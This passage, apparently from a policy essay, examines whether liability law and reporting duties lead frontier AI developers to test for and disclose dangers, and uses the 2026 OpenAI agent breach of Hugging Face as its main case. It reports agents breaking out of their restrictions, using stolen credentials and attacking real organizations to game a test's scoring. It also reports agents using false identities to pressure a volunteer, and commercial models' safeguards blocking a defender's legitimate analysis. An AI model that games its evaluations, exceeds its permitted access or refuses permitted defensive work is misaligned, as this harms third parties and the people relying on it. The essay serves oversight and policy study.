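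How much buyers then learn depends on how many firms can test at that price. If every firm can, they all test, and buyers correctly treat any product without published results as dangerous. If testing is far too expensive for half the firms, a quarter of all firms publish good results and another quarter hide bad ones. Buyers then expect harm of about 0.27 from a firm that publishes nothing, which is too high for an untested product and too low for one with a hidden danger.

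More testing isn't always better, though. Polinsky and Shavell show that when demand is a straight line, as it is here, a test is worth twice as much to society as to a firm that must disclose the result. The test is therefore worth at most 0.02 to society, less than the 0.03 it costs. Voluntary disclosure makes firms run the test, but in this example society would be better off if they didn't.

They find that, in general, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. In one of their examples, firms with cheap tests run them under both rules, so mandatory disclosure is better because firms must also reveal bad results. Total welfare is 0.79, compared with 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. They then make the dangerous version of the product much more common. A test costing 0.2 is now worth 0.175 to a firm under mandatory disclosure and 0.218 under voluntary disclosure, so firms run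 it only under voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure now gives slightly higher welfare, 0.163 compared with 0.15.

This calculation leaves out the effect of one firm's test results on other firms, which matters most for decentralized discovery. Polinsky and Shavell exclude it deliberately by assuming that each firm has a different product. Frontier models often share flaws, so testing one is worth more to society than the calculation suggests, but mostly if bad results become public. When tests cost little compared with what developers stand to gain from them, mandatory disclosure is clearly better for shared knowledge. When tests are expensive, developers may all comply with the rule but run so few tests that they have very little to disclose.

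Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose the results. Reporting laws can require some minimum testing, but regulators seldom know enough to require every relevant test. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

### Strict liability and harm that nobody can pay for

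Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm its product does, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this removes the difference between the two disclosure rules. Buyers who know they will receive full compensation have no reason to care how dangerous the product is, so a firm gains nothing by hiding a bad result. The firm still wants to know the danger, because its price has to cover the damages.

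In the worked example, damages of h per sale reduce the firm's profit to (1 − h)²/4, just as buyers' fear did. A test is therefore worth 0.01 to the firm under either rule. Strict liability removes the firm's motive to hide risks, but a test that costs 0.03 is still not worth running.

The result depends on the victims being buyers. If the harm falls on strangers, buyers ignore it, and nobody is liable, then the firm earns 0.25 whether or not the product is dangerous, and even a free test has no commercial value to it. If the firm must compensate the strangers, the test is worth 0.01 again. Strict liability therefore matters more when the victims are strangers. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), a survey of the theory, mentions a related argument by Polinsky and Shavell that the law should shift only strangers' losses to the firm, since buyers' own losses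 already affect the price.

The person who directly causes harm with AI may be a customer, and a customer who used a model to make a pathogen could never pay for the damage. In an analysis by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which Daughety and Reinganum cite, a manufacturer takes the right amount of care if the law makes it pay whatever part of strangers' losses the customer cannot.

But the developer may not be able to pay either. Bankruptcy caps what it can lose, so a company with assets of $200 billion has the same financial reason to prevent harm of $2 trillion as harm of $200 billion. If the firm in the worked example could pay for only a quarter of the damage to strangers, a dangerous product would cost it 0.1 per sale instead of 0.4, and the value of a test would fall to a sixteenth of what it was, from 0.01 to about 0.0006. If the victims are buyers, they bear whatever the firm cannot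 pay, so they care about the danger again and the firm again has a reason to hide it.

### When a developer is better off not knowing

In Polinsky and Shavell's model of negligence, courts set the standard of care correctly and firms know what it is, so every firm meets the standard and pays no damages. The results are the same as with no liability, and forced disclosure can still reduce testing. Real standards are less certain, and Daughety and Reinganum note that negligence with an uncertain standard works much like strict liability, because even a careful firm may lose in court. Frontier developers are probably in this position, since courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for them.

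Polinsky and Shavell leave out the possibility that a test result could help prove negligence. Suppose that a certain fault would give a model a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If harm occurs and the developer never tested for the fault, a court has a 20% chance of finding the developer negligent. If the developer's records show that it knew about the fault, the chance is 70%.

A developer whose model has the fault faces expected damages of $20 million if it never looked for the fault, and $70 million if it found the fault and did nothing. A repair would be worth up to $100 million to society, but the developer is better off never having looked unless the repair costs less than $20 million. If the repair costs $50 million, for example, a developer that knew about the fault would fix it, because the repair costs less than the $70 million in expected damages. But it would rather not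 know, because the repair costs more than the $20 million it expects to pay if it never looks.

Developers would save nothing by not testing if courts were as likely to hold them liable for failing to test when they should have as for testing and ignoring the result. Strict liability achieves this by making developers pay in full in both cases, provided that they can pay and victims can trace the harm to the model. Harsher damages do not solve the problem, because doubling the damages also doubles the extra amount a developer can expect to pay for having known about a risk.

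There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has skipped a safety test for legal reasons. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a team that decides not to run a test may leave no record of why. But developers have published many findings that a plaintiff could quote, such as the blackmail rates and missing filters that Anthropic has reported. Fear of lawsuits evidently does not stop all testing, and it may affect how staff describe results more than whether they look for them.

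### Recalls as confessions

The incentives change again once a product is in use. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and early studies soon suggested a risk to the heart. The company added new warnings but kept selling the drug until September 2004, when it recalled Vioxx after another study confirmed the danger. Thousands of people sued soon afterward. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) reports that Bayer faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before recalling it, and nearly 15,000 within a year of the recall. Some of those people would probably have sued anyway as the evidence grew, but customers, lawyers and juries learn from a recall that the manufacturer itself thinks the product is harmful.

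In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer learns that a product it has already sold may be dangerous. If it keeps selling, only some of the people who suffer the relevant harm win damages. If it recalls the product, all of them do, including past customers who might never have blamed the product and some whose injuries had another cause.

Suppose that 80% of these people would win damages without a recall, and that the manufacturer has already sold four units for every one it still expects to sell. A recall saves it from paying 80% of the harm from each future unit, but makes it pay the remaining 20% on each of the four past units, which comes to the same amount. The recall saves nothing in damages and loses the revenue from future sales, so the manufacturer will never choose it, however dangerous the product is. It also has no reason to pay for a study of the danger, because it would keep selling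 whatever the study found.

The problem gets worse the longer a product has been on sale. Before release there are no past customers to sue, so liability distorts a developer's decision much less. Ben-Shahar also shows that strict liability produces the right amount of research and the right recalls if consumers and courts know as much as the manufacturer, so the distortion comes from combining liability with private knowledge.

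Ben-Shahar's main remedy is to reduce a manufacturer's liability when it recalls a product. Courts can also exclude evidence of the recall. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, notes that a federal rule already keeps recall decisions out of trials and says this restores the proper incentives. That seems optimistic, since past customers can still learn from a recall whom to blame, even if no jury hears about it.

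Spier's own model is more favorable to liability. With no liability, a manufacturer that discovers a danger after the sale has no reason to warn anyone. Strict liability gives it some reason, though still not enough. The best results come from a duty to warn, under which the manufacturer pays for harm only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. More than 30 American states have adopted some version of this duty, which applies when a seller "knows or reasonably should know" of a substantial risk. Without the words "or reasonably should know", a manufacturer could escape the duty by not looking for risks. Spier admits that courts would need a very large amount of information to apply the rule accurately, including how many customers would stop using the product.

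### When liability rewards testing

In 2000 the retailer Williams-Sonoma heard from two customers who could not turn off the gas on a small grill. Nobody had been hurt. The company contacted nearly 1,000 buyers, offered each a full refund and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills. A fire would have been easy to trace to the grill, the buyers were easy to find, and the recall was cheap compared with a lawsuit over an explosion. Under those conditions, a company that fears liability has a strong incentive to act on bad news early.

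Ben-Shahar cites judges and a former drug regulator who expected liability to encourage companies to do more safety research and tell consumers more about risks. His model shows that liability does not always have this effect, but it does not show that they are usually wrong. Spier cites a study in which manufacturers started about 80% of American car recalls. These tended to be less expensive, while the government was more likely to start the larger ones. This fits the idea that companies readily fix problems that are cheap to fix and resist fixing expensive ones, though they may have started some of the voluntary recalls before a regulator could order them.

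A firm gains much more from testing if it can repair the faults it finds. Polinsky and Shavell leave out this possibility because their firms decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how dangerous it is. Suppose that in the worked example a firm under strict liability could remove the danger for 0.05, but only after a test had found it. A bad result would then leave the firm with 0.20 instead of 0.09. The test would be worth 0.065 instead of 0.01, so the firm would be willing to pay 0.03 for it.

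Liability can also give a firm a reason to publish its product's risks. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a strictly liable firm wants its customers to take precautions, because it pays for the accidents they fail to prevent. A developer that had to compensate the victims of a hospital's mistakes would want the hospital to know which diagnoses the developer's model gets wrong.

For AI, these conditions are most likely to hold for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The customer notices the loss and knows whose agent caused it, and the developer can afford the damages and the repair. The conditions are least likely to hold for the catastrophes in the strong version of the claim about concealment. Investigators may never establish which model helped someone make a pathogen, the damages could exceed any company's assets, and there may be no cheap repair for a model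 that has learned to deceive its testers.

Even when liability leads a developer to find and fix a fault, other developers may not hear about it. A carmaker has to tell owners before it can repair their cars, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it without telling anyone. It can therefore limit future harm without inviting lawsuits over past harm. Its customers are safer, but a rival whose model has the same fault still has to find it independently.

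## What missing reports do to shared knowledge, and what outsiders recover

Suppose five developers each run 200 similar trials of their AI agents, and each trial has a 1% chance of a dangerous event, such as an agent breaking into a system it should have left alone. The 1,000 trials should produce about ten such events. If developers report only one in five of these events, the public sees about two and estimates the chance per trial at 0.2% instead of 1%.

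A developer's own 200 trials are too few to make up for this. The chance that a given developer sees no dangerous event is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If all five developers shared everything, the chance that their shared record contained no event would be about 1 in 23,000. When they report only one event in five, that chance rises to about 13%, and their public record contains, on average, no more events than a single candid developer's would.

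Missing reports can easily change a decision. Suppose a developer will redesign its agents if the risk estimated from the public record exceeds 0.5%. The estimate exceeds that threshold about 93% of the time with full sharing, but about 2% of the time when developers report one event in five.

A partial record can mislead even a developer that already has good evidence. Its own 200 trials contain two events on average, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. If it adds the other four companies' 800 trials, with their 1.6 reported events, its estimate falls to 0.36%. The combined estimate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly the same as an estimate from the developer's own trials alone. But the combined estimate almost always makes the agents look safer than they are, whereas the developer's own estimate can be too high or too low.

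A reader who knew that developers reported one event in five could correct for the missing reports by multiplying by five. The estimate would be rough, because it would rest on only two reports, which could plausibly come from a true risk of anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If all ten events had been reported, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected estimate would still be right on average, and it would become more precise as trials accumulated.

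If nobody knows what share of dangerous events developers report, more trials do not help outsiders estimate the danger. Two reports in 1,000 trials are consistent with dangerous events in 0.2% of trials if developers report every event, 1% if they report one in five, and 4% if they report one in twenty. Twenty reports in 10,000 trials are consistent with the same three possibilities. Trends are also hard to interpret. If reports triple in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become more candid.

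The problem is worse when the reporting rate depends on how serious the event was. Suppose eight of the ten events are minor and two are severe, and developers report half of the minor ones and neither of the severe ones. Even someone who knew that developers report 40% of events overall would see four reports, correctly infer ten events, and wrongly conclude that all ten were minor. Reporting can also be biased toward severe events. If victims of the severe events complain, the public may hear about those two but none of the eight minor ones, which could have served as warnings.

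### The antidepressant trials

Researchers have measured this kind of distortion in medicine. A company seeking US approval for a drug must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and file the results, so the agency's files include trials that never reached a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared those files with the published literature for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

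| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% of them were positive, but the FDA judged 51% of all the trials to be positive. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full files did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug.

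Knowing how many trials were missing would not have fixed this. Journals published about 69% of the trials, including 97% of the positive ones, but only 8% of the others were published as not positive. The 11 trials that were wrongly presented as successes did more harm than the unpublished ones, because a reader would have counted them as evidence for the drug.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, so their count of missing trials does not prove concealment. They also found that each drug still did better than a placebo, so the literature was wrong only about how well the drugs worked. An error of that size might be tolerable for an antidepressant, but much less so for a safeguard that has to prevent a catastrophe.

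The trials tested whether a drug helped, which is not quite the same as testing whether a model is dangerous. More importantly, the FDA had the complete trial files. Nobody outside the frontier AI companies has a comparable file of their tests, so nobody can make the same comparison for AI.

### Who else could find out

Decentralists can answer that developers' reports are only one source of evidence. A company may notice that an agent has broken into its systems. A rival may find the same flaw in its own model, an independent tester may reproduce the failure, and a journalist may hear about it from staff. To hide the event, a developer would have to keep it from all of them.

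Suppose each of these four has an independent 30% chance of discovering a given event. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, and with ten such observers it would be 97%. This is a good argument for having many observers, and it holds even if every developer is dishonest.

Victims, rivals and testers can usually discover an event only if it leaves a trace outside the developer's computers. If one event in five leaves such a trace, four observers will find about 15% of all events and ten will find about 19%, but no number of observers can find more than 20%. Journalists are a partial exception, because an employee can tell them about an event that left no outside trace.

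Outsiders' findings could also help estimate the reporting rate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked. In the same way, if outsiders find five dangerous events and developers had already reported two of them, developers probably report about 40% of such events. If developers have reported four events in all, there were probably about ten events in total.

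This works only if outsiders are as likely to find the events that developers withhold as the ones they report. But a developer has more reason to report an event that somebody else is about to expose. Suppose developers report four events, and all four are among the five that outsiders find. The same calculation gives a reporting rate of 80% and a total of five events, which is half the true number.

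### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident is an unusually good test of the decentralists' answer because several organizations have published dated accounts of it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
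|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar activity, and they let the test continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, shuts it down, and resumes testing two days later |
| July 9–13 | The intrusion, which reaches Hugging Face's main systems on July 11 |
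| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing the source |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | An alert inside OpenAI starts an investigation, which connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 27–28 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline, and OpenAI adds to its announcement |
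| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using software that sorts security alerts with AI. In its notice of July 16, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, that it had informed law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was behind it. It had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Forlini (2026) reported later that month, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that these models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Decentralists can fairly cite this switch as support for having many developers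 with different policies.

Identifying the source of the attack took evidence from both companies. The July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. The company replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

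Hugging Face might therefore have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, though neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed the server's name or understood what it meant. By July 20 OpenAI knew that its victim had this clue and that law enforcement was involved. It made the right decision the next day, but any other choice would have been reckless. Its behavior in July is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the victim had noticed nothing.

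The first announcement also made OpenAI look better than the full story did. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also caught its agents breaking into Hugging Face. The August report made clear that OpenAI had not detected that break-in.

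Journalists corrected this impression about a month before OpenAI did. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI noticed the problem only after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not say what they were (Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, 2026). The August report confirmed the main point. Accounts of the first contact still differ. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeats a statement by Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and others that the companies first communicated on July 20. Perhaps they did not count the question OpenAI asked as an ordinary customer on July 17.

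OpenAI wrote on July 28 that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, which it did not name. Reuters also reported that one of the agents' routes ran through Modal Labs, a cloud computing company (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). Modal confirmed that the agents had used a customer's unprotected code on its platform, but said that its own systems were not breached.

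### Five weeks of waiting for details

In July, executives at other AI companies asked OpenAI for much more detail than it had given them. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

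Some of the delay was reasonable. OpenAI had to reconstruct what a very large number of agents had done, and software makers needed time to repair flaws before attackers read about them. Early accounts also contained mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections Hugging Face made to its own timeline, including how long the attack lasted and who had set up the code on Modal's platform. He argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting because they show readers what the organizations knew at each stage.

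OpenAI disclosed some of its findings before its August 26 report. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff, speaking at a security conference on August 5, traced the origins of the breach to early May. The report then described the warnings that OpenAI had missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those warnings and also noted the embarrassing disclosure that the agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own network. No outside victim could have revealed the late-May observation or the June 27 decision to let the test continue. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both, although by then several state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents and one had sent a subpoena.

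The outside review corrected the public explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models were looking for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. A developer relying on OpenAI's account might try to prevent a similar incident by hiding the answers more carefully, but that would not stop agents that already have them.

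But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered only the period OpenAI set, June 26 to July 13, and focused on its last week. It did not cover the incidents in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited the reviewers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, no redaction was important to its conclusions.

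METR also disclosed that some of its decisions about drafting and redactions were affected by the concern that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident, though it stood by its conclusions. Outsiders who depend on a developer's invitation are less independent than those who find the evidence on their own.

Some things remained undisclosed after August 26. OpenAI's report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the main omission as the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, which would help other developers judge whether their own tests invite the same behavior. OpenAI said in July that its models had used "a few accounts" during other tests, but its August report does not describe those cases. It also did not explain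 why the late-May observation never reached the people who handled the July 5 incident, saying that it was still reviewing the matter. Each omission may have a good reason, such as a promise of confidentiality to the unnamed service.

### What one disclosure set off

The strongest evidence for the decentralists is what other organizations did after July 21. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and it encourages other laboratories to run similar searches.

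The news then reached other developers through a shared supplier. Anthropic's incidents involved tests run with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website in a similar test, according to an August 4 statement by OpenAI (2026). Both companies' models had targeted a real organization because it shared a name with a fictional one. Irregular had probably checked its other clients' tests after hearing from Anthropic, though none of the three companies has said so.

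A Meta model had done something similar in tests with Irregular. Meta did not announce this. The public learned of it from Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) the same day, August 6.

On July 28, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests and stopped the test within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI published its findings within about a week, and it had less commercial reason than a developer to withhold them.

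AISI's test had begun on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It later admitted it had not reconsidered this practice quickly enough as models improved. So a public warning does not guarantee that even an expert reader or a central body with a safety mandate will act on it in time. AISI is closer to being such a body than any of the companies are.

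Willison (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Google knew in July of three cases in which its Gemini model had broken into real companies' systems, but disclosed them in September only after the newspaper asked. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

Google's explanation may be sincere and does not prove concealment, but the details would have been useful to others. Anthropic had reported that its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, while an older one continued, and it cautioned that three cases were too few to show a pattern. Google withheld three more cases in which a model stopped. That evidence was partly reassuring, so a company's silence about an incident does not always mean that the incident was damning.

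Within two months of the breach, a victim, a rival, an independent tester and journalists had each revealed at least one incident. This closely matches what decentralists predict. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of danger, because most of these incidents happened before anyone was looking for them, and reports rose suddenly in July and August largely because people had started looking.

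The published rates differ widely for similar reasons. Anthropic found unauthorized intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorized actions in about one run in twelve. AISI gave its agents internet access in a single, very hard challenge and counted a wider range of behavior. Anthropic's total included many tests in which an intrusion was unlikely. Outsiders can see that the two rates are not comparable because both organizations published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. They cannot make that check for Google, which reported three incidents without the number of runs.

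### What the breach shows about the reply

The reply to the decentralists assumes that developers usually get evidence of danger before anyone else. But a developer can hold records that show a danger without having read them. OpenAI had such evidence in May, but the people who needed it did not know OpenAI had it. Hugging Face learned of the intrusion about a week before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible.

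This makes the breach a weaker example of concealment than critics of OpenAI might expect. OpenAI could not have hidden the intrusion between July 13 and July 19 because it did not know about it. Its own account of the earlier warnings describes poor internal communication, not a decision to keep quiet. That account is incomplete if two employees' reported warnings to executives about monitoring were as clear as House Democrats later suggested, but even then the failure would be not acting on a warning. Whether or not the law required a report, better incentives to publish would have done little to disclose information that had not reached the right people in OpenAI.

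The delay still did harm. Eight weeks passed between the late-May observation and OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic found its own incidents only three days after the announcement. If OpenAI had understood and shared what its team saw in May, other developers could have searched their records in June, and Irregular might have repaired its tests a month earlier. OpenAI did follow the software industry's established custom of reporting flaws in other companies' products. On July 6, it privately reported a flaw to the maker of the software that its agents had taken over. But there was no comparable custom of reporting that agents were cooperating in ways their developer had not intended.

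Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to surface while they are still small, and the breach partly fits that expectation. It was serious enough for a victim to notice, but Hugging Face recovered, and many organizations learned from it. However, the even smaller failures of May and June surfaced only after the breach did. The strong version of the claim about concealment depends on whether the first failure that outsiders notice will always be one they can survive. They survived this one, but as Dubach points out, a single unusual case cannot show how often such things happen.

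### Where outsiders see least

The incidents that outsiders have uncovered are a biased sample, because they exclude those that nobody uncovered. The known cases still indicate which kinds of evidence are hardest to recover.

Outsiders cannot easily gather evidence about models that a developer has not released. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. Independent testers could not have examined it beforehand, and they cannot repeat the experiment now because OpenAI has locked the model away. Testers may soon have public models of similar ability, but OpenAI traced part of the behavior to rewards that the model's predecessors received in training, and testers cannot check that explanation with a different model.

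Near misses with no victim are even harder to find. Hugging Face noticed the agents because they entered its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed what agents did within OpenAI's network in late May. Victims can also miss an intrusion. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations. By July 30, Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had detected anything. If Anthropic had said nothing, those incidents might never have become known.

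The number of unreported near misses could be large. Reuters (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had recently discovered other past breakouts, but could not establish how many OpenAI was investigating. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California became public only in November, and it took an official with subpoena power to obtain that total. Some of these incidents may have been trivial. Still, for four months the public had a detailed account of the worst case and hardly any information about the rest, as expected when reports depend on victims.

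Journalists can find incidents without a victim, but they need a source, and sources can take a long time to come forward. In early 2023 a hacker stole information about OpenAI's technology from the company's internal messages. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that executives decided not to announce the theft because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and that they did not inform the FBI. The public learned of it in July 2024, more than a year later. A delay like that might do little harm when the secret is an old theft, but it would be far too long for a warning about a model that will be succeeded within months.

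If a developer declines to run a test, outsiders can learn the result only by running it themselves on a released model. Records that nobody has read are almost as hard to use, because even a developer that is trying to be candid can report only what it has found. OpenAI had software that could monitor its agents' reasoning, but did not run it on the tests that led to the breach. It later calculated that the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic held the transcripts of its April intrusion for about three months before it examined them. Its July search also missed the January incident it came across in August.

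## Reporting duties, confidential channels and government secrecy

Governments can order developers to hand over evidence of danger that outsiders cannot find themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. But the laws define these incidents so narrowly that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably did not count.

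### What the state laws require

New York and Illinois closely followed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

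Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents. The report can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of a model.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
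| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

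All three states require the developer to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

The differences matter most for a developer that would rather not know about an incident. In California the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so it might argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can start once the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. New York can also tighten its rules without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that a new state office may require more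 reporting, including information after an incident. California's agency has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Late changes weakened SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. At the revenue Anthropic reported in August 2025, it would take in $1 million in less than two hours. The fine alone would do little to deter a large developer from hiding an incident, though the developer would also risk a scandal if the incident came out.

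All three laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition helps against partial disclosure, which a duty to report incidents does not cover.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include serious harm to property or the environment, with no billion-dollar minimum. But the definition is based on harm that has already happened, so it excludes most near misses.

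### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The three state laws use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk (one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
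- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the category for deception could apply. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and doubted that the breach met all of them.

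The agents had broken out of OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. That looks like deception, but they may have used every means they had without trying to hide anything. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not expected an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's capabilities raise that risk a little, and a breach without injuries is far less serious than mass casualties.

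The August finding that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring makes deception more plausible, since fooling the scoring is closer to deceiving OpenAI than stealing the answers would have been. Still, a scoring program is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and the condition about catastrophic risk would also have to be met. The state said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

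In this case the gap in the law did the public little harm. OpenAI announced its role the day after it connected its agents to the attack, two weeks before a California report would have been due. Its August report also contained far more than the few lines the state requires. The gap matters more when no victim has gone public. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable only if someone gets hurt. No known injury resulted from the three intrusions that Google kept to itself until September, or from the more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

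Arnold and Llerena also object that, under these categories, the law requires a report only once the developer knows that a model deceived it or that catastrophic risk has grown. A developer often cannot tell whether either has happened until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

California has begun to respond. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request fits OpenAI's interests, because a company that has already admitted its failures looks better once its rivals have to admit theirs. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop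 new AI safety plans* (2026).

The order also convened a group of experts, whose recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, baseline state standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, so the narrow categories stay in force until the law changes.

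### A lower threshold, and a duty to look

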